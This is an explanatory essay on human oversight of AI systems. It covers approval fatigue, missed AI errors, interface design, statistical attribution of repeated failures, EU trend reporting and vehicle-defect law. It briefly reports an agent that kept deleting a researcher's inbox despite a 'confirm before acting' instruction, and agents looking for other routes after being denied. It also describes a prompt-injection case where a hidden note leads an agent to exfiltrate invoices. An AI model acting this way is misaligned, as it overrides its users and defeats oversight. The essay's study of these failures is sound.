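The way an AI presents its answer may also matter. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their minds. In 48 decisions, a physician who had started with the right answer received a wrong one from the AI:

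| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Gave up the right answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported the AI's answer | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| At least one source supported it | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The difference is large, but Chanda and colleagues did not control which wrong answers came with convincing sources. Those answers may have been to harder questions, or physicians who already doubted their own answers may have judged the sources more generously. Trusting the sources was also a reasonable habit, so physicians who did so were not obviously careless. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported the AI, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise.

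These physicians gave up a right answer in about a third of the 48 decisions, even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Committing first should help, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources in both orders. This average improvement doesn't show which order helps them catch wrong advice, since they may gain more from the AI's correct answers than they lose from its errors.

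### Rare errors and falling vigilance

Each time an AI succeeds, its supervisor has a little less reason to inspect the next output. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the defect. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

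Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks (61%). The failure rate was 50% (12 of 24) when the defect came immediately after a visible failure and 91% (10 of 11) when one correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of the tasks across participants, so the difference probably isn't explained by some people being more careful than others. A single success may have been enough to make people relax. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

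Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so these participants were probably more vigilant than people whose AI rarely fails.

### Alert and approval fatigue

People who hear many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, as in the FDA's example of the overheating device. Something similar happens when an AI agent keeps asking for permission. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, which takes 50 minutes a day. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, the developer will spend about 21 hours reading for every dangerous request, and approving requests without reading them will almost always turn out fine.

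Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and should be approved. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back when a decision seems to deserve their attention.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a clearly dangerous command by hiring 1,053 testers and swapping one into each session in place of a normal request. The testers approved it 910 times, a miss rate of 86%. The rate was about 83% early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

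The rise during a session fits approval fatigue but does not prove it. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous request at random, and testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Its other comparison is more useful for attributing the misses. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 of the 910 that testers had approved. Adding such a check is a feasible change to the task, so most of these misses were design-induced. However, Anthropic published the results to support making that check the default, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment.

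Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with AI agents. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Switching off a safeguard is deliberate, but it may still be what Reason calls a system-induced violation if nobody could do the job with the safeguard on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals by software practitioners may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

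### A lack of independent evidence

A supervisor can read every request carefully and still have no way to recognise a bad one. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the line does not show the script's contents.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when supervisors get more information. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless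 to anyone who does not know where the file's contents came from.

Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the approval screen, judged 12 requests each. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
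| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

This is the most direct answer to the attribution question, because the miss rate fell by more than half when the interface changed. Hossain and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to the screens at random, and groups of 20 can differ by chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the extra reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). Organising the facts made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens.

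People can miss an AI's errors even when they have access to the evidence, because they don't know what to look for. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did some checking beyond what the study required. But in 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants obtained evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

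The supervisors rarely knew they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer that asks supervisors whether they feel able to catch errors will therefore learn little about whether they actually catch them.

### Time pressure

None of these experiments gave comparable people different amounts of time, so the evidence on time pressure is weaker than people often assume. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have spent it fixing the code afterwards.

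Supervisors can miss errors because they have too little time to check the AI's work properly. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A deployer can do the same calculation before anything goes wrong. If a careful check takes 40 seconds and the schedule allows 15, no supervisor can check every answer carefully.

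Better evidence can make the shortage of time worse. In the approval experiment, people with the full log took more than twice as long over each decision as people with the short description. A company that adds the log but still expects the same number of decisions per hour may lose much of the benefit.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's other concern was that supervisors would lose the skill to take over. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

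The coding experiment gives mixed support. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so skill clearly seemed to matter. But people who often delegated work to AI agents did no worse than those who seldom did. The study had 36 participants and measured them only once, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline.

Loss of skill can look like individual error. Suppose a radiologist who has relied on a tool for five years misses a bleed that a colleague from a hospital without the tool would see. Compared with that colleague, the radiologist looks unusually poor. A fairer comparison would also include colleagues who have had the same training and used the same tool for five years. If they miss the bleed too, the likely cause is how the hospital organised the work. The miss is design-induced if regular practice without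 the tool would have preserved the skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures to preserve skills, but a hospital would still have to show that its own measures reduced the miss rate.

### Responsibility without authority

Supervisors may notice an error but be unable to stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Denying an agent's request may not be enough either, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal.

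Sterz and colleagues, whose account of oversight Faas, Kerstan and colleagues use, say that an effective supervisor needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly. The manufacturer and deployer largely determine the first two, the deployer's schedules affect the third, and only the fourth sounds like a matter of character.

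A three-month study suggests that the work itself can wear supervisors down. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors' job included reviewing at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and writing feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The team used this feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to assess the feedback's quality before letting it affect students. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their interventions made any difference.

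The researchers then made six changes to the interface and kept the same tutors. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with one another. But they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The researchers concluded that a better interface could not solve this, because the tutors needed to see their feedback change something. The study used questionnaires, meetings and workshops and did not count missed errors, so it shows how supervisors can lose motivation but not how many more errors they then miss.

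### Remedies that did not work

Explanations of an AI's reasoning are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record of helping people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much unless the explanations also made its answers easier to check. They also cite an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

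Reducing the number of approval requests can fail too. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. A third left some decisions to an automated reviewer.

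The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the agent carried out 60% of the unwanted actions in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided each action separately and 46% in the group with the automated reviewer. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about.

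The groups in Yan's study may not have been fully comparable, because recruitment for the group with rules continued after random assignment had ended. Some of the "unwanted" actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, may also have been welcome, so approving them may not have been an oversight failure. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent make that call, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

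When a remedy fails, an investigator has less reason to claim that it would have prevented an error. The failure does not shift the blame to the supervisor, because a different remedy might still work. For example, if rewriting the rules screen doesn't help, having an automated check block the most dangerous actions might.

### How much depends on the supervisor?

Some supervisors do weigh an AI's advice and reliably catch its errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians had the right answer and thought the AI's sources did not support its wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. With the AI, the 46 physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one did worse.

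Going by the published totals of the coding experiment, six people fixed both of their silent defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none. If everyone had had the same chance of fixing each defect (28 in 71), about six people would have fixed both, 17 one and 13 none. Luck alone could therefore produce almost the same pattern, so these results don't show that the six were diligent and the 14 careless. Two tasks per person are too few to rule out real differences, though, and the higher success rate among advanced programmers suggests that some exist.

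Whether participants fixed a defect depended more on the defect than on their skill. They fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. An investigator should therefore compare supervisors on the same errors, because someone who misses hard errors may be more capable than someone who catches easy ones. However, the gap between tasks does not prove that the misses were design-induced, because it does not show that any feasible change would have made the hard defect easier to find.

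Effort varied within the same person as well. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, most rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They gave these ratings without being told which tasks had defects, so the ratings are some evidence that diligence matters. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. If a supervisor in a hospital gave that explanation for missing an error that colleagues with the same workload and tool caught, a finding of individual error would be reasonable.

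A person who rejects every output will catch every error, so a high catch rate doesn't prove good supervision. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A comparison of supervisors should therefore count both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject.

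## When do repeated failures point to a defect?

Supervisors will miss some of an AI system's errors however well it is designed, so a large enough deployment always produces repeated failures. If radiologists across a country face 100,000 wrong scores a year and catch 99% of them, they still miss 1,000. The pattern of misses can therefore be much better evidence of a defect than their number, which proves little. After a single missed bleed, an investigator has to work out whether colleagues would have missed it too, but after 60 the investigator can check who missed them, on which screens and on which shifts.

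### Who missed what, and where

Two hypothetical insurance companies each have 20 reviewers who check an AI system's decisions on claims, using a separate screen for each of six claim types. At each company, the reviewers have missed 60 of the system's errors. At Company A, three reviewers missed 48 of those errors. At Company B, 18 reviewers missed at least one, but 45 of the misses happened on the same screen.

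Suppose that each AI system made 480 errors in total, divided evenly, so that every reviewer faced 24 errors and every screen displayed 80.

| Group | Errors faced | Errors missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: three reviewers | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Company A: the other 17 | 408 | 12 | 3% |
| Company B: one screen | 80 | 45 | 56% |
| Company B: the other five screens | 400 | 15 | 4% |

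Chance alone cannot explain either pattern. If everyone at Company A had been equally likely to miss an error, the three people with the most misses would typically have had 16 or 17 between them. If misses at Company B had been equally likely on every screen, the worst screen would typically have had 13 or 14.

Company A's figures serve as a substitution test, because 17 other people used the same tool and screens and caught nearly all the errors. Individual error is therefore the leading explanation. At Company B, the reviewers who missed more than half the errors on one screen caught 96% of the errors on the others. They evidently had the skill and were paying attention, so the investigator should look at that screen and the work people do on it.

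These counts could be misleading without the number of errors each group faced. If Company A's three reviewers had handled most of the work and faced 384 of the 480 errors, their miss rate would have been 12.5%, the same as everyone else's. The same would be true of Company B's screen if it had displayed 360 of the errors.

The investigator also needs to know how the company found the misses. If an auditor rechecks every claim from one screen and only a few from the others, that screen will appear to have the most misses even if reviewers do equally well on all six. The errors may also differ in difficulty, as they did in the coding experiment. Seeding similar errors on every screen would deal with both problems.

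One cause can be mistaken for another. Company A's three reviewers might be the only people who work nights, in which case the data can't show whether the errors come from the reviewers or the shift. Swapping their shifts with those of three day workers for a few weeks would help. The three might also have joined after the company shortened its training. Or they might be colour-blind and using a screen that marks doubtful decisions in red and sound ones in green. The company could prevent those errors by adding a symbol, so the errors would be design-induced as well as individual.

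A uniform miss rate is the hardest pattern to interpret. If every reviewer misses about 12.5% of the errors on every screen and every shift, the company can't tell from its own data whether a better system would halve that rate or whether people can't do much better. It would need an outside comparison.

### When a cluster misleads

Criminal courts have had to deal with clusters of events around one person. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was arrested on suspicion of murder in 2001, received a life sentence, and was declared innocent by the courts in 2010. According to the Royal Statistical Society, suspicions of medical murder often arise from an unusual number of deaths among one professional's patients. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) warns that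 in such cases it may be uncertain whether anyone committed a crime, so investigators have to consider other explanations for the deaths.

Accusing someone of missing an AI error is much less serious, but the reasoning can go wrong in the same way. Someone notices a cluster, becomes suspicious, and then treats the same cluster as evidence for the suspicion. Each insurance company has 20 reviewers and six screens. If it also has three shifts, an analyst can compare 29 groups with the rest. With a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the analyst should expect one or two groups to stand out even if nothing is wrong. The analyst can guard against this by treating the first pattern as a hypothesis and checking it on new errors. Patterns as extreme as those at Companies A and B would still appear in the new errors, but a pattern like 15 misses on a screen where ten were expected might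 not.

### How strong is the evidence?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose supervisors miss 5% of errors with an adequate interface and 30% with a poor one. A deployer seeds 20 errors and the supervisors miss six. Each miss is six times as likely with the poor interface (30% against 5%), so it multiplies the ratio by 6. Each catch is less likely with the poor interface (70% against 95%), so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. For six misses and 14 catches:

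(0.30 / 0.05)⁶ × (0.70 / 0.95)¹⁴ ≈ 46,656 × 0.0139 ≈ 650

The result favours the poor interface by about 650 to 1. An investigator who heard about the six misses but not the 14 catches would have calculated odds of 46,656 to 1. If the six misses had come from 60 trials, the evidence would have favoured the adequate interface by about 310 to 1.

The odds that the interface is poor depend on both the 650 to 1 ratio and how common poor interfaces are. If only one in 100 is this bad, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 6.6 to 1, a probability of 87%. The ratio also compares only two explanations. The result would be equally likely if the supervisors were exhausted and would miss 30% of errors on any interface.

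The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one outcome does not affect or predict another. Suppose the deployer had only ten errors and showed each one twice to the same person, who gave the same answer both times. The second showing adds no information. That leaves three misses in ten trials, and the ratio falls from 650 to about 25. Real trials are rarely exact copies, but they are partly dependent when one tired reviewer makes several of the misses, colleagues discuss a case, or a slow network disrupts a whole afternoon of reviews.

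The 5% benchmark matters even more, and it is often a guess. The table shows how the ratio for the same six misses in 20 trials changes if supervisors with an adequate interface miss more than 5% of the time.

| Miss rate with an adequate interface | Ratio in favour of the poor interface |
|---|---|
| 5% | 650 to 1 |
| 10% | 22 to 1 |
| 15% | 4 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.8 to 1 |

If the true benchmark is 10% and the trials are also repeated pairs, only about 5 to 1 remains.

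The 30% figure also needs a source. Six misses in 20 is exactly 30%, so an investigator who chose that figure after seeing the result would have chosen the one that maximizes the ratio. An investigator who had predicted that a poor interface would cause a 50% miss rate would get a ratio of 125 to 1 from the same data.

### Why a comparison is stronger than a count

Comparing error rates between systems replaces the guessed benchmark with a measured one. *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* reports an experiment on prescribing software with error rates close to those in the example. Participants made errors, including wrong doses, routes and durations, in 38 of 128 orders (29.7%) with a commercial system and in 7 of 128 (5.5%) with a prototype that automatically put the reason for the drug on nearly every order. The 95% confidence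 interval for the difference runs from 15 to 33 percentage points.

The 38 errors alone could not show whether 29.7% was high for this kind of work. Comparison with the prototype showed that it was, and that a better design was feasible. The same participants used both the prototype and a commercial system, so differences between people cannot easily explain the result. However, the participants made these prescribing errors themselves, so the experiment does not show how well people would catch an AI's errors.

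An older version of the same product can serve as the comparison. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, describes a study by Orenstein and colleagues of redesigned order forms for children's blood transfusions. Ordering errors fell significantly, including transfusions that ran too fast, but safety outcomes did not change during the study. Most ordering errors harm nobody, so a study may need far more patients to detect a change in injuries than in errors. A deployer that tests a new review screen should count missed errors rather than wait for injuries to fall.

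Comparisons over time can mislead because other things change as well. A company that introduces a new screen after a bad quarter may also hire more staff, and reviewers may be more careful because they have heard about the bad quarter. If the bad results were partly due to chance, some improvement would be likely anyway. Randomly assigning reviewers to the old or new screen during the same weeks avoids most of these problems.

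Comparing sites helps show whether repeated failures come from the product or from how organisations deploy it. If ten hospitals use the same AI tool and radiologists at only one of them miss many of its errors, the investigator should start with that hospital's staffing, training and settings. If radiologists miss many errors at all ten, the tool becomes the more likely cause, unless the hospitals share a bad practice.

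American hospitals already run a test of their prescribing software that allows this kind of comparison. They enter test orders based on real medication errors and record whether the software detects the danger. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* found that one vendor's product scored 94% with all its functions enabled, and compared this with the scores of hospitals that had installed it. If a hospital using the same product scores well below 94%, the obvious thing to check is how it set up the software.

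Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, used 8,657 yearly results from a test of the same kind. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, but scores varied considerably between hospitals and between vendors. This variation suggests that neither the product nor the deployment explains all of the failures. The test covers only what the software catches, so an equivalent test of human oversight would have to record what the supervisor did about each seeded error.

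### Why counts of reports mislead

Most organisations have reports rather than seeded errors. The reports usually lack totals, and their number depends on people's willingness to write them. Suppose reviewers miss 100 errors a month and people report 5% of the misses, producing five reports. A newspaper then covers the system, and people start reporting 20%. If the reviewers also become more careful and miss only 80, there will be 16 reports, more than three times as many as before, even though the reviewers missed fewer errors.

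Babic and colleagues point out that some AI devices may dominate the FDA's reports simply because their manufacturers are more diligent about reporting. Similarly, the team with the most reported misses within a company may be the one whose manager takes reports seriously.

More informative reports would make patterns easier to recognise. On its *Human Factors* page, the FDA tells hospitals that other users may repeat a use error with similar or worse consequences, and asks them to report near misses as well as harm. In its example of a good description, a nurse misunderstood a pump's default settings and accepted the wrong concentration, so the patient received three times the intended dose. Three hospitals that each reported "wrong dose" might have unrelated problems, but if all three described a nurse accepting the same default, an analyst would have a reason to examine that default.

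An organisation can also search its records for errors instead of relying on people to report them. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* reviews studies in which software looked for orders that a clinician had probably entered for the wrong patient. In most of the studies that included interviews, researchers contacted clinicians shortly after the event. In the largest set of interviews, with almost 300 clinicians, technological factors were the main contributors to the errors.

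The review also shows why an obvious design explanation still needs checking. One study classified only 10% of wrong-patient orders as the result of clicking on a neighbouring name in a list, so spacing out the names would have left most of the problem in place. A deployer of AI could run a similar search for outputs that a supervisor accepted and somebody later reversed, although this would miss any mistakes that went unnoticed.

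### Trend reporting under Article 88

European law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report some patterns of events even when no single event is serious. Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) covers a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. Manufacturers must report the increase if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. They report serious incidents individually under a different article.

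An increase has to be an increase over something, and Article 88 uses the "foreseeable frequency or severity" in the manufacturer's own technical documentation and product information. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the period over which it counts events, and sets out both in its plan for monitoring the device after sale. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from the Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how this should work:

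1. The manufacturer sets thresholds for how often each kind of event may happen and how severe it may be.
2. It collects events from all over the world and compares them with the thresholds.
3. If a threshold is crossed, it makes a preliminary analysis of the possible cause and the risk, and reports the trend to the authorities in the countries where the events happened.
4. It takes corrective action, which may be a design change, new labelling or training.
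5. It files a final report. The action can count as effective when, for example, the number of events has fallen below the threshold and no new countries are affected.

Authorities can make their own assessment and require further measures. A parallel rule for laboratory tests suits AI errors better because it covers a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the manufacturer's stated performance. The MDCG draft gives the example of more false negatives than the documentation describes.

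Article 88 can miss a defect in a tool that reads scans, because a use error caused by inattention does not count as an incident. Suppose radiologists at 30 hospitals accept a wrong score, and the manufacturer attributes each miss to inattention. None of the 30 misses enters the trend count, so the one procedure that could have revealed a common cause never starts. A manufacturer should look for patterns across all the misses before deciding what caused each one.

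The final step is also weak, because the number of events can fall when hospitals use the tool less or stop reporting. A manufacturer should also check the rate before it concludes that a remedy worked.

A European Commission proposal of December 2025, which the Council of the EU has published, would remove the rule's condition that the risks be unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. Manufacturers would have to report some increases earlier, but they would still set the baseline. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote in December. The existing wording applies until the reform becomes law.

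### When the baseline is the problem

A test for increases cannot detect a rate that has always been too high. Suppose a manufacturer monitors 200 seeded errors a year and its documentation gives an expected miss rate of 30% for supervisors. Sixty misses a year would match the documentation, and the increase would not be statistically significant until the total reached about 72. If the expected rate were 5%, 16 misses would be a significant increase.

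A baseline can also drift. Under the MDCG draft, a new kind of event becomes "expected" once the manufacturer has analysed it, and the manufacturer includes its frequency in the documentation. This gives the manufacturer a sensible starting point for tracking a trend, but resetting it every year to the previous year's total could hide a steady rise. Suppose supervisors miss 10, 14, 19, 25 and 32 errors in successive years. No year is significantly worse than the one before, yet supervisors miss more than three times as many errors in the last year as in the first.

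An entire industry can come to accept a high failure rate. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* cites a national sample in which American hospitals' record systems still failed to prevent 33% of known serious medication errors in 2018, and says that clinicians override many of the alerts. A hospital with a 33% failure rate would be typical, so comparing it with other hospitals would not reveal the problem.

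The prescribing experiment suggests a better source for a baseline, because only a comparison with a different design showed that the commercial systems' error rate was not normal for prescribing. A manufacturer should therefore base its threshold on how well supervisors perform with the best interface and workload it can feasibly provide. It should also keep the original figure on record whenever it revises the threshold.

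## When does the law treat foreseeable human failure as a defect?

US vehicle safety law lets a regulator infer a defect from a record of failures, even if careless owners helped to cause them. The rule comes from a dispute over truck wheels, and the regulator later relied on it when drivers failed to supervise Tesla's Autopilot. The EU's rules on AI and on product liability also account for foreseeable human error. When lawyers file citations invented by AI, however, courts punish each lawyer for not checking them, no matter how many others have made the same mistake.

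### Overloaded trucks

Between 1960 and 1965, General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes broke suddenly. The government sued to make GM warn the owners and submitted sworn statements from 160 of them, reporting 436 broken wheels. GM replied that owners had overloaded the trucks, often with large camper bodies, and that a wheel is not defective if it fails only when people ignore the weight limit. The trial judge disagreed and held that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever their cause.

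*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a federal appeals ruling from the D.C. Circuit, held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes owner abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not gross abuse. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count.

A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. The court said that whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts and how much the part matters to safety. The rate for comparable parts gives a regulator a benchmark that the manufacturer did not choose.

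The court also decided that, for a part meant to last as long as the truck, the government need only show a significant number of failures that pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must then prove that gross abuse caused them. Without this rule, the government would have to show that nobody had grossly overloaded any of the trucks whose wheels broke. By analogy, the maker of an AI tool who blames supervisors for repeated misses would have to prove that the supervisors' conduct was worse than anyone should have expected. No court has to apply the rule that way, because the statute covers only vehicles and their equipment.

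What GM could foresee depended partly on what it had told owners. Every truck carried a plate giving a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated for only 5,500 to 6,700. The manual's table of loaded weights left these wheels out. An owner who found the 1,800-pound limit for one tyre and multiplied it by four would get 7,200 pounds, when the correct figure was 6,000. A Chevrolet brochure showed a truck of this series carrying a camper and towing a boat. GM's lawyer had said "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The court thought a load of 12,000 pounds would be different, even if a handful of owners might try it.

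GM argued that it had done enough by writing to owners about the dangers of overloading. The court disagreed because GM had warned about certain uses without admitting that anything was wrong with the wheel. A software company does much the same when it responds to a series of missed AI errors by reminding supervisors to check carefully.

The court sent the case back without finding the wheels defective, so that GM could try to prove gross abuse. The kind of failure mattered greatly thirteen years later in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). The government claimed that a range of GM cars skidded because their brakes locked too early, and it lost. The court called this sort of circumstantial evidence "starkly different" from evidence of many broken wheels. A skid can come from the brakes, the road or the driver. A missed AI error is more like the skid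 than the wheel, since there is no broken part to examine and a person is always involved. This makes it especially important to compare designs.

### Designing for distraction

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2016), relied on the 1975 ruling in its guidance on automated vehicle technology to say that predictable abuse can make a vehicle defective. A design that does not guard against "reasonably foreseeable driver distraction or error" may present an unreasonable risk.

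One of its examples is an electronic gearshift that gives the driver no click or other physical cue. Drivers may get out wrongly believing the car is in park, so the manufacturer should provide an effective warning or a safeguard, such as immobilising the car when the door opens. Another example is a partly automated car that lets the driver give up control but does not adequately provide for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back.

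The guidance has no legal force, and the word "may" leaves room for argument. Still, NHTSA treats inattention as something manufacturers must plan for, whereas EU guidance on medical devices excludes errors caused by inattention from its definition of an incident. NHTSA also says that a pattern of failures isn't needed to show a defect when the cause is known, so if engineers can already see why software is hazardous, it is defective before anyone crashes.

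### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed and following distance. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so a crash on Autopilot can be an oversight failure. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at accident scenes.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 such crashes. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before the collision.

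The cars had detected all 11 drivers' hands on the wheel. Nine of the drivers received no alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those received none at all during that period of Autopilot use. Most of the drivers therefore seemed to be meeting the requirements of the monitoring system, which checked for hands on the wheel, but a person can hold a wheel without watching the road. NHTSA noted that misuse by a driver does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable.

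By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
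| The car left the road on a wet or otherwise slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

In at least 13 fatal crashes, foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role.

An attentive driver could have prevented or softened all 211 of the frontal collisions, but the fair substitute in the substitution test is an ordinary driver who has used Autopilot for as long and may also have stopped paying full attention. NHTSA found the same pattern across every Tesla model and hardware version, and it also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. Autopilot took a great deal of control and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on their attention were weak. NHTSA concluded that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

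The closing summary does not include the distance driven on Autopilot or the crash rate of comparable cars, so the 467 crashes cannot show that Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. They do support the narrower finding that Autopilot needed better checks on drivers' attention, because the crashes fell into recognisable patterns and NHTSA could identify the feature that explained them.

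### A recall of two million cars

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. In its report to NHTSA, Tesla said the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Electrek (2024), Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings and alerts.

The remedy was an over-the-air software update. It included extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, according to a description quoted by Teslarati. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose automatic steering.

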